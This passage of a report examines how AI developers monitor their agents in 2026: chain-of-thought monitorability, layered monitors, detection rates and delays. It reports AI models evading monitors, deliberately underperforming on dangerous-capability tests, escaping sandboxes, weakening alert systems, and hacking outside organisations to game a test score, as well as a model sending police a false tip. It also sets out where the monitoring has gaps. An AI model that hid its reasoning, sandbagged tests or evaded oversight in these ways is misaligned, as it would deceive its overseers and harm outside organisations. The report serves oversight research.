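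Pachocki's remaining reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. AISI tested Astra on competition maths problems without allowing it any written reasoning. AISI estimated Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes, meaning it solved about half of the problems that take a skilled person that long. Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. But even a much smaller rise would make monitoring harder, because monitors can judge only a model's actions when its harmful behaviour needs no written reasoning.

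OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra controls its reasoning so well. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that grading the reasoning directly didn't cause this control, and quite confident that Astra's design didn't either.

The design has worried people anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. If other companies copy the technique and take it further, they may build models whose reasoning no person can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made this point to Pachocki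 and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### What monitors missed in Astra

OpenAI also tested the monitors, because a model that can hide something may still be caught. It used a suite of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues). In each test, Astra does a task and a second model, here Sol, acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. The question might be whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer, which method Astra used, or whether Astra cheated. Depending on the test, the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

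The score rewards a monitor for catching real cases and for leaving innocent ones alone:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases cleared).

A monitor that flags everything scores zero (1 × 0), while one that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9).

Monitors that read only the reasoning generally scored lower on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, most of the gap closed. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning seemed independent of that opinion.

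Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily. But monitors that read everything did worse on Astra at most lengths.

Nobody in those tests asked Astra to evade anything. In a further set, OpenAI told it to misbehave and to hide the fact:

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor reads only the reasoning | Monitor reads everything |
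|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted server | Missed some attacks | Caught every successful attack |
| Escape a sandbox and switch off a test monitor | Missed some escapes | Caught every escape |
| Sabotage copies of OpenAI's own services | Missed far more than with Sol | Missed almost none |
| Secretly solve a hard maths problem during other work | No separate figure | Caught every attempt |
| Deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
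| Deliberately do badly in a coding test | Caught none | Caught about 2% |

The monitors in the right-hand column differed. The sabotage test used a monitor with instructions written for that test. OpenAI's everyday system did less well on it, and sometimes didn't give Astra's sabotage a high enough priority to page the security team. The last two rows used the first layer of the everyday system, which looks for misbehaviour in general.

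Those two rows are still the most worrying, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model failed or didn't try. In the test of dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when asked to. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but very few of Astra's. Developers use tests like this to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that could fail them unnoticed might get weaker safeguards than it should.

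In the planted-server test, OpenAI also tried telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor, which had caught every attack before, missed some. This is closer to Astra evading the monitor on its own, although OpenAI had told it to attack the server.

The secret maths problem is the most reassuring test. OpenAI chose problems that Astra can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and Astra never managed to conceal that reasoning in ordinary text. OpenAI concludes that Astra can probably evade monitors only on tasks that need no written reasoning. That is a limit, but if AISI's time horizons are roughly right, the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning grew a lot in a single generation.

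OpenAI's main defence of the release is that Astra misbehaves less often. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and got 34 flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so some of the improvement could come from Astra writing less of its reasoning down. Astra's reasoning also expressed suspicion that the task was a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, though the improvement remained when OpenAI excluded those cases.

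However, Astra probably is better behaved than Sol on the tasks OpenAI tried, since tests that count actions also favor it. After an automatic safety check had refused a command, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. If Astra did misbehave, it would be harder to catch than Sol.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

OpenAI broke the rule against grading the chain of thought by mistake. In reinforcement learning, another language model often scores each attempt at a task. In parts of the training of several OpenAI models, these graders had access to the reasoning as well as the result. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on earlier training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

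OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got the same monitorability, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that its evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern is that both of OpenAI's measurements could miss a small effect that still matters.

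In the review's hypothetical example, a model reveals power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scores, and the grader marks it down only in those cases. The penalty would affect 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, apparently by mistake.) Average scores would hardly change. But frontier training is so large that even a tiny fraction of it may involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the question. The model could learn to stop mentioning its goals without losing them, and its reasoning would otherwise look normal.

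OpenAI ran experiments in which it graded the reasoning, and found no substantial change in the properties it checked. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood's reviewer found this compelling for those properties, but noted that rare admissions of bad goals might disappear at a different speed. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such evidence. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still catch a model planning something damaging, because the plan would show in its reasoning, but developers would lose an early warning about the model's goals.

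Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that later models could partly inherit the damage if a developer begins their training with reasoning from earlier models.

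Redwood's reviewer suspects that this kind of inheritance matters more than the small accident at OpenAI. Spillover, in which training a model to write acceptable answers also changes how it reasons, might matter more too. Preventing accidental grading is still worth doing, but it won't preserve honest reasoning by itself.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

A monitor can also draw the wrong conclusion when it has plenty of reasoning to read. One example comes from four incidents Anthropic examined, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet through a configuration mistake and published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

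Anthropic later gave the record to a monitor built on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, and Anthropic judged that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The claim in the reasoning that nothing was real had evidently led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted.

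These figures come from one monitor and one incident and leave out false alarms, so they aren't enough to conclude that monitors do better without the reasoning. A monitor that flags half of the actions in a real attack might also flag half of the actions in a legitimate exercise.

In another of the incidents, the reasoning had the opposite effect. An unreleased research model broke into other people's systems, and the monitor would have raised the alarm only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Given only the commands and their results, the monitor did not raise the alarm.

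A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm. That would probably have caught all three incidents on which Anthropic tried the monitor, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

Anthropic can't be sure whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. In reruns, the model continued when researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The monitor has the same difficulty whether the model is lying or has convinced itself that what it wrote is true. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but the figures so far come from Anthropic.

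### Probes and confessions

If models write less, or write misleading things, developers can try to read their internal state instead. Pachocki wants to combine the two kinds of monitoring, and OpenAI is investigating activation probes and similar methods. Some of the published results are promising, but they aren't yet good enough for these methods to replace monitoring what models write.

Anthropic took the probes it already used to stop people from hacking with Claude and tested them on three of its incidents. When applied only to the model's actions, the probes flagged more than 40% of the steps in each incident, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Mythos 5's story about a simulation made no difference, because the probes detect hacking, which Mythos 5 was doing. But the probes would flag an authorised exercise just as readily, so Anthropic leaves them switched off during cybersecurity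 tests.

Anthropic also used a technique that turns a model's internal numbers into short text descriptions. The descriptions suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed that it was in a simulation. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, so it is more useful to investigators than to a monitor that has to stop an action within seconds.

Pachocki also lists confessions, in which the model finishes a task and then writes a separate report on whether it broke any rules. Training rewards the report only for honesty. The idea is appealing because the model has access to its own internal state, which an outside monitor may not be able to interpret.

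Anthropic's interviews with its models give some idea of how well self-reports might work, although the company hadn't trained these models to confess. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about its reasoning right after a harmful step, it admitted bias only about 23% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acknowledged the bias nearly every time, but they were judging another model's steps.

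The answers also depended on how researchers questioned the models. Claude Opus 4.7 answered in 75% of cases that it had permission to enter a company's system, but when researchers asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Investigators can therefore follow up on an admission, but they can conclude little from a denial.

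Like the chain of thought, all of these methods can become unreliable when developers train against them. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops firing, the model may have changed its behaviour, or only the pattern that the probe looks for. Developers will need to keep some probes out of training, just as they try to avoid grading the chain of thought.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

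Pachocki doesn't think the decline is inevitable. He hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will let OpenAI make the chain of thought more informative again. The company is also investigating why Astra has greater control, to see whether it can reverse the change in future models.

Astra's results partly support him. Its reasoning reveals much more when it is longer, and AISI could usually follow it despite its compressed style and some obscure phrases. A developer could therefore require longer reasoning for sensitive work and pay for the extra computing. But AISI saw early signs that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later stages of a long task, where agents do most of their work.

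Newer models reason with less bias by at least one measure. Anthropic scored its models from 1 (best) to 10 on how much they distorted evidence to justify a preferred action. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. More alignment training reduced the distortion further. Less biased reasoning is less likely to mislead a monitor, but this doesn't help when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

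On a pessimistic view, all three of Pachocki's reasons come from what customers and developers want, which is agents that communicate, follow instructions closely and solve problems quickly. Developers will find it much harder to keep a fix that makes a model slower or less capable than one that does neither.

If monitorability falls in the next generations as it did with Astra, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept a fall beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. It hasn't published the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

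## What do developers' monitors catch today, and how quickly?

In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes. Anthropic took about seven months to find out that one of its models had broken into another organisation's system in January. OpenAI was probably faster mainly because it was monitoring the whole training run in which its model escaped, while Anthropic was checking only a small sample of the traffic that contained its incidents. As monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. An agent that no monitor examines may therefore have no oversight at all.

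### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the monitoring that the company expanded after the break-in at Hugging Face. The system has four layers, and each one spends more computing on fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explain how they work:

1. Activation probes scan the model's internal state for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms. It is still assessing whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity that they don't flag.
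2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history, check what a test was for, and run code in a sealed-off environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other machine records and past incidents, and then decides whether to alert a person.

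A comparison with network logs could have exposed Claude Mythos 5's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation, because the logs would have shown traffic to real machines.

OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that require someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it does no immediate harm, and OpenAI compares that investigator's reports to find patterns that recur across cases. Such comparisons could help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents worked together.

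OpenAI monitors frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, with the reviewing model alone, without using the probes first. The reviewing model runs at set points in the agent's work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within another 15 minutes. So even after that change, an agent that misbehaves just after a check could continue for about 45 minutes before anyone hears of it, unless the system pauses it first, as it can for some critical alerts.

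OpenAI mostly reviews actions after they have happened. AI News, describing the monitor OpenAI was using in March 2026, reported a plan to move towards blocking high-risk actions before they run. During training, when a sample sets off a monitor, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves the model's reward unchanged, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its misconduct. But training may then keep rewarding the misconduct until engineers fix the task that allowed it.

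The monitors can still influence training indirectly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks the number of flags during a training run and uses it to decide whether to continue or modify the run. This gives the model much less incentive to hide misbehavior than a penalty on each flagged sample would. But a developer that keeps adjusting its training until the flags disappear could end up with a model that misbehaves just as often but less visibly.

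### The limits OpenAI admits

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most of the work done by models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November its monitoring of frontier models included all internal deployments that use tools.

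A developer can be wrong about how much of its agents' activity it monitors. In March, AI News reported that less than 0.1% of agent activity at OpenAI was outside the monitor's coverage. Outside testers have since found gaps in the monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes one gap at OpenAI, where about 10% of Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed between May and July. That is at least a hundred times the share reported in March, though the two percentages may not count the same activity. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems.

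OpenAI also acknowledges that it gets too many false alarms to keep all its alerts on around the clock. Only alerts about frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts about other traffic go out during working hours, except for internal Codex use, which the monitors examine without sending alerts. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert about it within 30 minutes. This would help a great deal at night, provided false alarms didn't stop too much legitimate work.

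OpenAI's monitoring is more limited outside the company. A version of the system monitors customers' use of tools with the models that OpenAI considers most dangerous in cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. But it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers, and it covers only some kinds of requests from customers' software. Promises not to retain customers' data can also limit what the system can read.

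The most important missing information is the monitors' detection rates. OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but, as Diario TI notes, it hasn't published the rates. It has said that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on Terra and Luna, two other models from the same family. Part of that advantage came from OpenAI tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that a better model makes a better monitor.

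A monitor that does well on transcripts of simulated attacks may do worse on real transcripts, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave differently. OpenAI says that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. But it also found that models that scored better in one such test tended to behave better in real use, so artificial tests can still be useful for comparing models.

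The agents may also interfere with the monitors. According to Ghaffary (2026), OpenAI found that its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during two coding tasks, and the company had no satisfying explanation (*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

### How much two imperfect layers catch

Without published detection rates, the best anyone outside can do is to assume some and see how the system would perform. Suppose that the probes flag 90% of harmful cases and that the reviewing model recognises 80% of the harmful cases it receives. Both numbers are assumptions, and only the 5% sample is OpenAI's. The reviewer receives the 90% that the probes flag plus a twentieth of the 10% that they miss, so

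P(first two layers catch it) = (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05) × 0.80 = 0.724, or about 72%.

Without the random sample, the answer would be exactly 72%, so the sample does almost nothing to stop any particular act when the probes work well.

The sample is much more useful when the probes fail completely. If a new model misbehaves in a way that the probes can't recognise, the first two layers catch only 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%, of these acts. But if the model repeats the misbehaviour, and each act has an independent chance of being caught, the monitors have about a 50% chance of catching at least one by the seventeenth act (1 − 0.96¹⁷) and a 98% chance by the hundredth. The developer can then retrain the probes. The sample can therefore reveal common problems that the probes miss, but it offers very little protection against a model that does something terrible once.

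For frontier training and Codex, which skip the probes, the same assumptions give a catch rate of 80%. Sending everything to the reviewer takes more computing, but it removes one step where a real case could be missed.

Alerts limited to a 40-hour working week cover about 24% of the week's 168 hours. If an agent is equally likely to misbehave at any hour, and someone has to respond within minutes to prevent the harm, the chance of stopping it falls from 72% to about 17% (0.724 × 0.24), even if the later layers never lose a real case. OpenAI could raise that chance more by extending its alert hours than by perfecting its monitors. Alerts at all hours would raise it to 72% with the imperfect detection assumed here, while perfect detection with alerts only in working hours would raise it to 24%.

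### Why false alarms are so hard to avoid

OpenAI can't simply switch on the night-time alerts, because most of what its agents do is innocent. When harmful acts are very rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. If r is the share of activity that is harmful, d the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and f the share of innocent cases that it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f).

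Anthropic's monitoring gives a rough idea of r. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get round a restriction in under 0.01% of its completions (single stretches of output) and transferred data without authorisation in under 0.0002%. These figures include only the cases that Anthropic's monitors found, so the true rates could be higher.

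At a rate of two in a million, ten million completions would contain 20 unauthorised transfers. The table tracks them through three layers like OpenAI's, leaving out the probes. The share each layer passes on is assumed.

| Stage | Real cases left | Innocent cases left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents write | 20 | About 10 million | 0.0002% |
| Reviewer flags 80% of real cases and 0.1% of innocent ones | 16 | 10,000 | 0.16% |
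| Investigator keeps 90% of real cases and 1% of innocent ones | 14.4 | 100 | 13% |
| Comparison with network records keeps 95% of real cases and 5% of innocent ones | 13.7 | 5 | 73% |

If a reviewer wrongly flags only one innocent case in a thousand, a person checking its flags directly would still go through about 600 innocent cases for every real one. The later layers filter out enough false alarms to make the remaining flags worth reading, but they also drop a few more real cases. By the end, the layers together have missed about six of the original 20 real cases.

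Serious break-ins are rarer still. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million innocent transcripts would raise about 480 false alarms across 481 million transcripts. If those four incidents were the only real ones, more than 99% of the alarms would be false, but a responder would still have to take each one seriously.

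A developer can reduce false alarms by having a monitor check for something specific, such as whether a sealed-off machine contacted the internet. That question has a definite answer, which should almost always be no. Whether an agent did anything wrong is more open to interpretation, so a cautious monitor will often raise an alert. This may be partly why frontier training can have alerts at all hours, since OpenAI now runs that training without live internet access. The same check would be less useful in ordinary office work, where agents contact outside machines all day for good reasons.

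### Anthropic's delayed review and Google DeepMind's prototype

Anthropic described its monitoring in an August 2026 risk report, which covers information up to 15 July. According to Diario TI's summary, an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the work is over, using weaker models than the ones being monitored. A separate monitor searches the training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor. The company also says it monitors the systems where most high-risk internal use takes place, but it gives no percentages.

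For part of its traffic, Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample, or one transcript in 500. Even if the monitor that reads the sample is perfect, the chance that it sees at least one of n harmful transcripts is only

1 − 0.998ⁿ.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web. A monitor that randomly samples about 0.2% of runs would have a 0.8% chance of reading any of the four. The model would have had to attack in about 350 runs for that monitor to have an even chance of reading one. Such a small sample can't be relied on to catch a rare attack, but it can measure how common a habit is, since a fault in 2% of transcripts would show up about four times in every 200 sampled.

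Human review was also slow. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the risk report in October and found that people were looking at cases days after they were flagged. It agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. If that is right, the same monitoring would give much less protection against a more capable model.

Anthropic has since added faster checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects, in real time, when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Together with the monitor that screens every action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, it lets Anthropic prevent harmful acts that OpenAI might discover minutes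 later. A monitor that reads the whole transcript afterwards is still useful, because an early step in a harmful plan may look innocent until the agent has taken further steps.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less about its results. In its roadmap of 18 June, the company treats agents as potentially disloyal employees and borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of human attackers' techniques. A prototype monitor reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after they were finished, and the company based a live monitor of Gemini Spark, another of its agents, on that prototype. The company says most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or from agents being too eager to finish a job, not from hostile intent.

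That is plausible, and it fits what Anthropic has said about its own models. But an overeager agent that deletes a database can do as much damage as a hostile one. A million tasks is a substantial trial, but outsiders can't compare this monitor with the others without knowing how many flags it raised, what share of them people confirmed, and how long it took before anyone looked. John Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice-president of security, told Fortune that part of the plan was already in use, but the company hasn't specified which part.

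### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of IM1, a research model it uses only internally. The test, ExploitGym, was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around the controls and coordinated their work on a message board they had improvised inside a store of software packages.

METR, which investigated the incident independently, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for its platform. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

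Hundreds of agents broke into another company for the sake of a test score, without being told to. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary. If so, the attack came from an exaggerated form of reward hacking.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. It moved to contain them and told the public the next day. OpenAI therefore took about nine days from the start of the attack, and four days from the disclosure, to connect it with its own test.

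OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't have its misalignment monitors switched on for these internal cybersecurity tests, so the incident doesn't show whether they could have recognised the attack. There were also earlier signs to find. Diario TI reported in August that OpenAI's agents had been sharing software flaws weeks before the attack.

Developers have some reason to leave monitors off during hacking tests, so this could happen again. A hacking test consists of behaviour that a monitor should flag anywhere else, so an ordinary monitor would raise alarms constantly. Anthropic leaves its hacking probes off during cybersecurity tests for the same reason. The tests in which agents practise their most dangerous skills are therefore the hardest to monitor with general tools. They need monitors that can distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on anything else.

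### What the replay proves

When OpenAI replayed the attack with its newer monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes its staff would have had enough time to interrupt the agents.

The result does show that the agents left plenty of evidence and that a monitor no more advanced than today's could detect the incident. If the expanded system had missed it, OpenAI would have had good reason to rebuild the system.

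It is much weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI designed the expanded system after studying this one and also uses recorded incidents to test and improve its monitors. The monitors may have improved in general, but they could also be fitted closely to the Hugging Face case and remain weak against an attack that begins differently.

The recorded agents also couldn't respond to being watched. Live agents might notice a monitor and write down less of their reasoning or move their conversation elsewhere. Newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. A transcript from IM1 may therefore be easier to read than one from its successors.

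A replay measures when the alert goes out, but not how quickly people respond. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, so an alert 30 hours earlier might well have reached someone on the Friday. If the agents had escaped late on Friday evening, the same alert could have waited until Monday morning under OpenAI's present rules for evaluations. OpenAI also hasn't said how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised in the surrounding weeks, and a team that gets many false alarms may dismiss a real one.

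A new incident is better evidence because nobody could have prepared the monitor for its details. OpenAI has one such incident, the September escape. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it, and OpenAI later paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment.

This supports the system, but a single success can't establish a detection rate. Monitors that catch only 5% of escapes would still have a 5% chance of catching one out of one, so by the usual 95% standard, this result rules out only detection rates below 5%. Ten catches out of ten would rule out rates below about 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. People also know about the September escape because the monitors caught it, and an escape they missed might still be unknown.

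OpenAI could produce much better evidence without waiting for accidents. It already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its training systems and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. It could record how many of those attempts the monitors flagged, how soon, and how many false alarms they raised over the same period. Even a small set of attacks would be more informative than a perfect replay if the people who built the monitors hadn't seen the attacks beforehand.

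### Incidents that took months to find

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic didn't intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find the incidents.

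The cause was less dramatic than at OpenAI. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is usual in capability tests. The sandbox had therefore failed before the models did anything, and the tests relied on sparse monitoring to detect the failure.

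The earliest of these breaches dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, but no monitor at Anthropic had flagged them. The company searched for and found them because a competitor, OpenAI, had admitted to a similar problem. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do the same kind of search.

Anthropic's initial review was large but left out a separate batch of transcripts, which the company came across in August while compiling material for METR. According to SecurityWeek, that batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a test. The review could find incidents only in the files Anthropic included, much as a live monitor can catch only the activity that passes through it.

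A less serious case took more than two months to find. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It sent the police a false tip, written as though by someone who remembered seeing a person near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police department called the 72-day delay unacceptable and said Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September.

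In its disclosure of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic confirms that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The two dates come from the police.

The false tip shows why a monitor can have difficulty recognising a harmful act even when the act is simple. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions could have read the whole transcript and found no violation. To catch the tip, it would have needed to recognise that a made-up memory about a murder is harmful when it reaches a real police force. Nothing on the sender's side stopped the submission, but the police department's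 filter marked it as spam and never passed it on to the centre that handles urgent reports.

Anthropic's disclosure describes three other kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed a limit in one of its own web tools. In most of these cases, the model was trying to finish a task after the ordinary way was blocked. Some cases involved U.S. federal, state or local government websites, and Anthropic informed each agency and the White House. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says those it has found so far had minimal effects.

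The delays vary enormously:

| Incident in 2026 | Who discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model reaches the internet during training, September | OpenAI's live monitors | 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | About 9 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip, July | Anthropic | 72 days |
| Claude models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
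| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaches another organisation, January | Anthropic, while collecting material for METR | About 7 months |

These detection times don't allow a fair comparison between the companies. The fastest detection came after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to its worst failure, and most of the slow ones involved tests that Anthropic had run before it made similar changes. A developer that searches hard for old incidents also records longer delays than one that never looks. Still, only a live monitor with staff on call detected an incident quickly enough for anyone to intervene while it was happening.

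Outside testers who specialise in finding dangerous behaviour have also failed to contain it during tests. AISI has acknowledged an incident in its own testing, and Diario TI reports that a British evaluation linked agents from OpenAI and Anthropic to 19 unauthorised actions on the internet.

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded partly by cutting off live internet access, Anthropic in all its internal evaluations and OpenAI in frontier training. This makes a slow or mistaken monitor less dangerous, because an agent has to break through the containment before it can reach anyone else. Developers can't cut off access for most agents in everyday use, which need to send messages, search the web and change files on other machines to be useful.

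## Can monitoring research speed up as fast as AI development?

Developers have to rebuild their monitors, or at least test them again, for each new generation of models. How far a monitor falls behind in the meantime depends on the age of the model inside it and on how fast AI is improving. If an ability doubles every d months, a monitor built on a model that is L months old watches a brand-new system that is

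2^(L/d)

times as able on that measure. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four months, the new system is about 2.8 times as able. With the same lag and a doubling time of seven months, it is about 1.8 times as able.

How far a monitor falls behind depends only on the ratio of its lag, L, to AI's doubling time, d. If neither changes, the gap can stay the same for years even as AI improves exponentially. But if AI speeds up and the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a developer has to cut the lag from six months to about 3.4 to keep the gap at a factor of 1.8.

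Monitors lag behind the newest models partly by developers' choice. A developer could nearly eliminate the lag by using its newest model as the monitor, but it would then be trusting a model it has barely tested.

The effect of a capability gap on detection varies greatly from one task to another, as it did in the oversight games, so the formula doesn't give a detection rate. A ratio of 2.8, for example, doesn't mean that the monitor misses 2.8 times as many attacks.

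### How fast the watched systems are improving

The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks (in human working time) that a model can complete, usually with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every seven months over the whole period from 2019. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter 80% success rate. At these rates, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 to about four during a six-month lag.

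Nobody can say with confidence whether the trend has changed since then, because the best models have reached the limit of what the test can reliably measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level by the spring.

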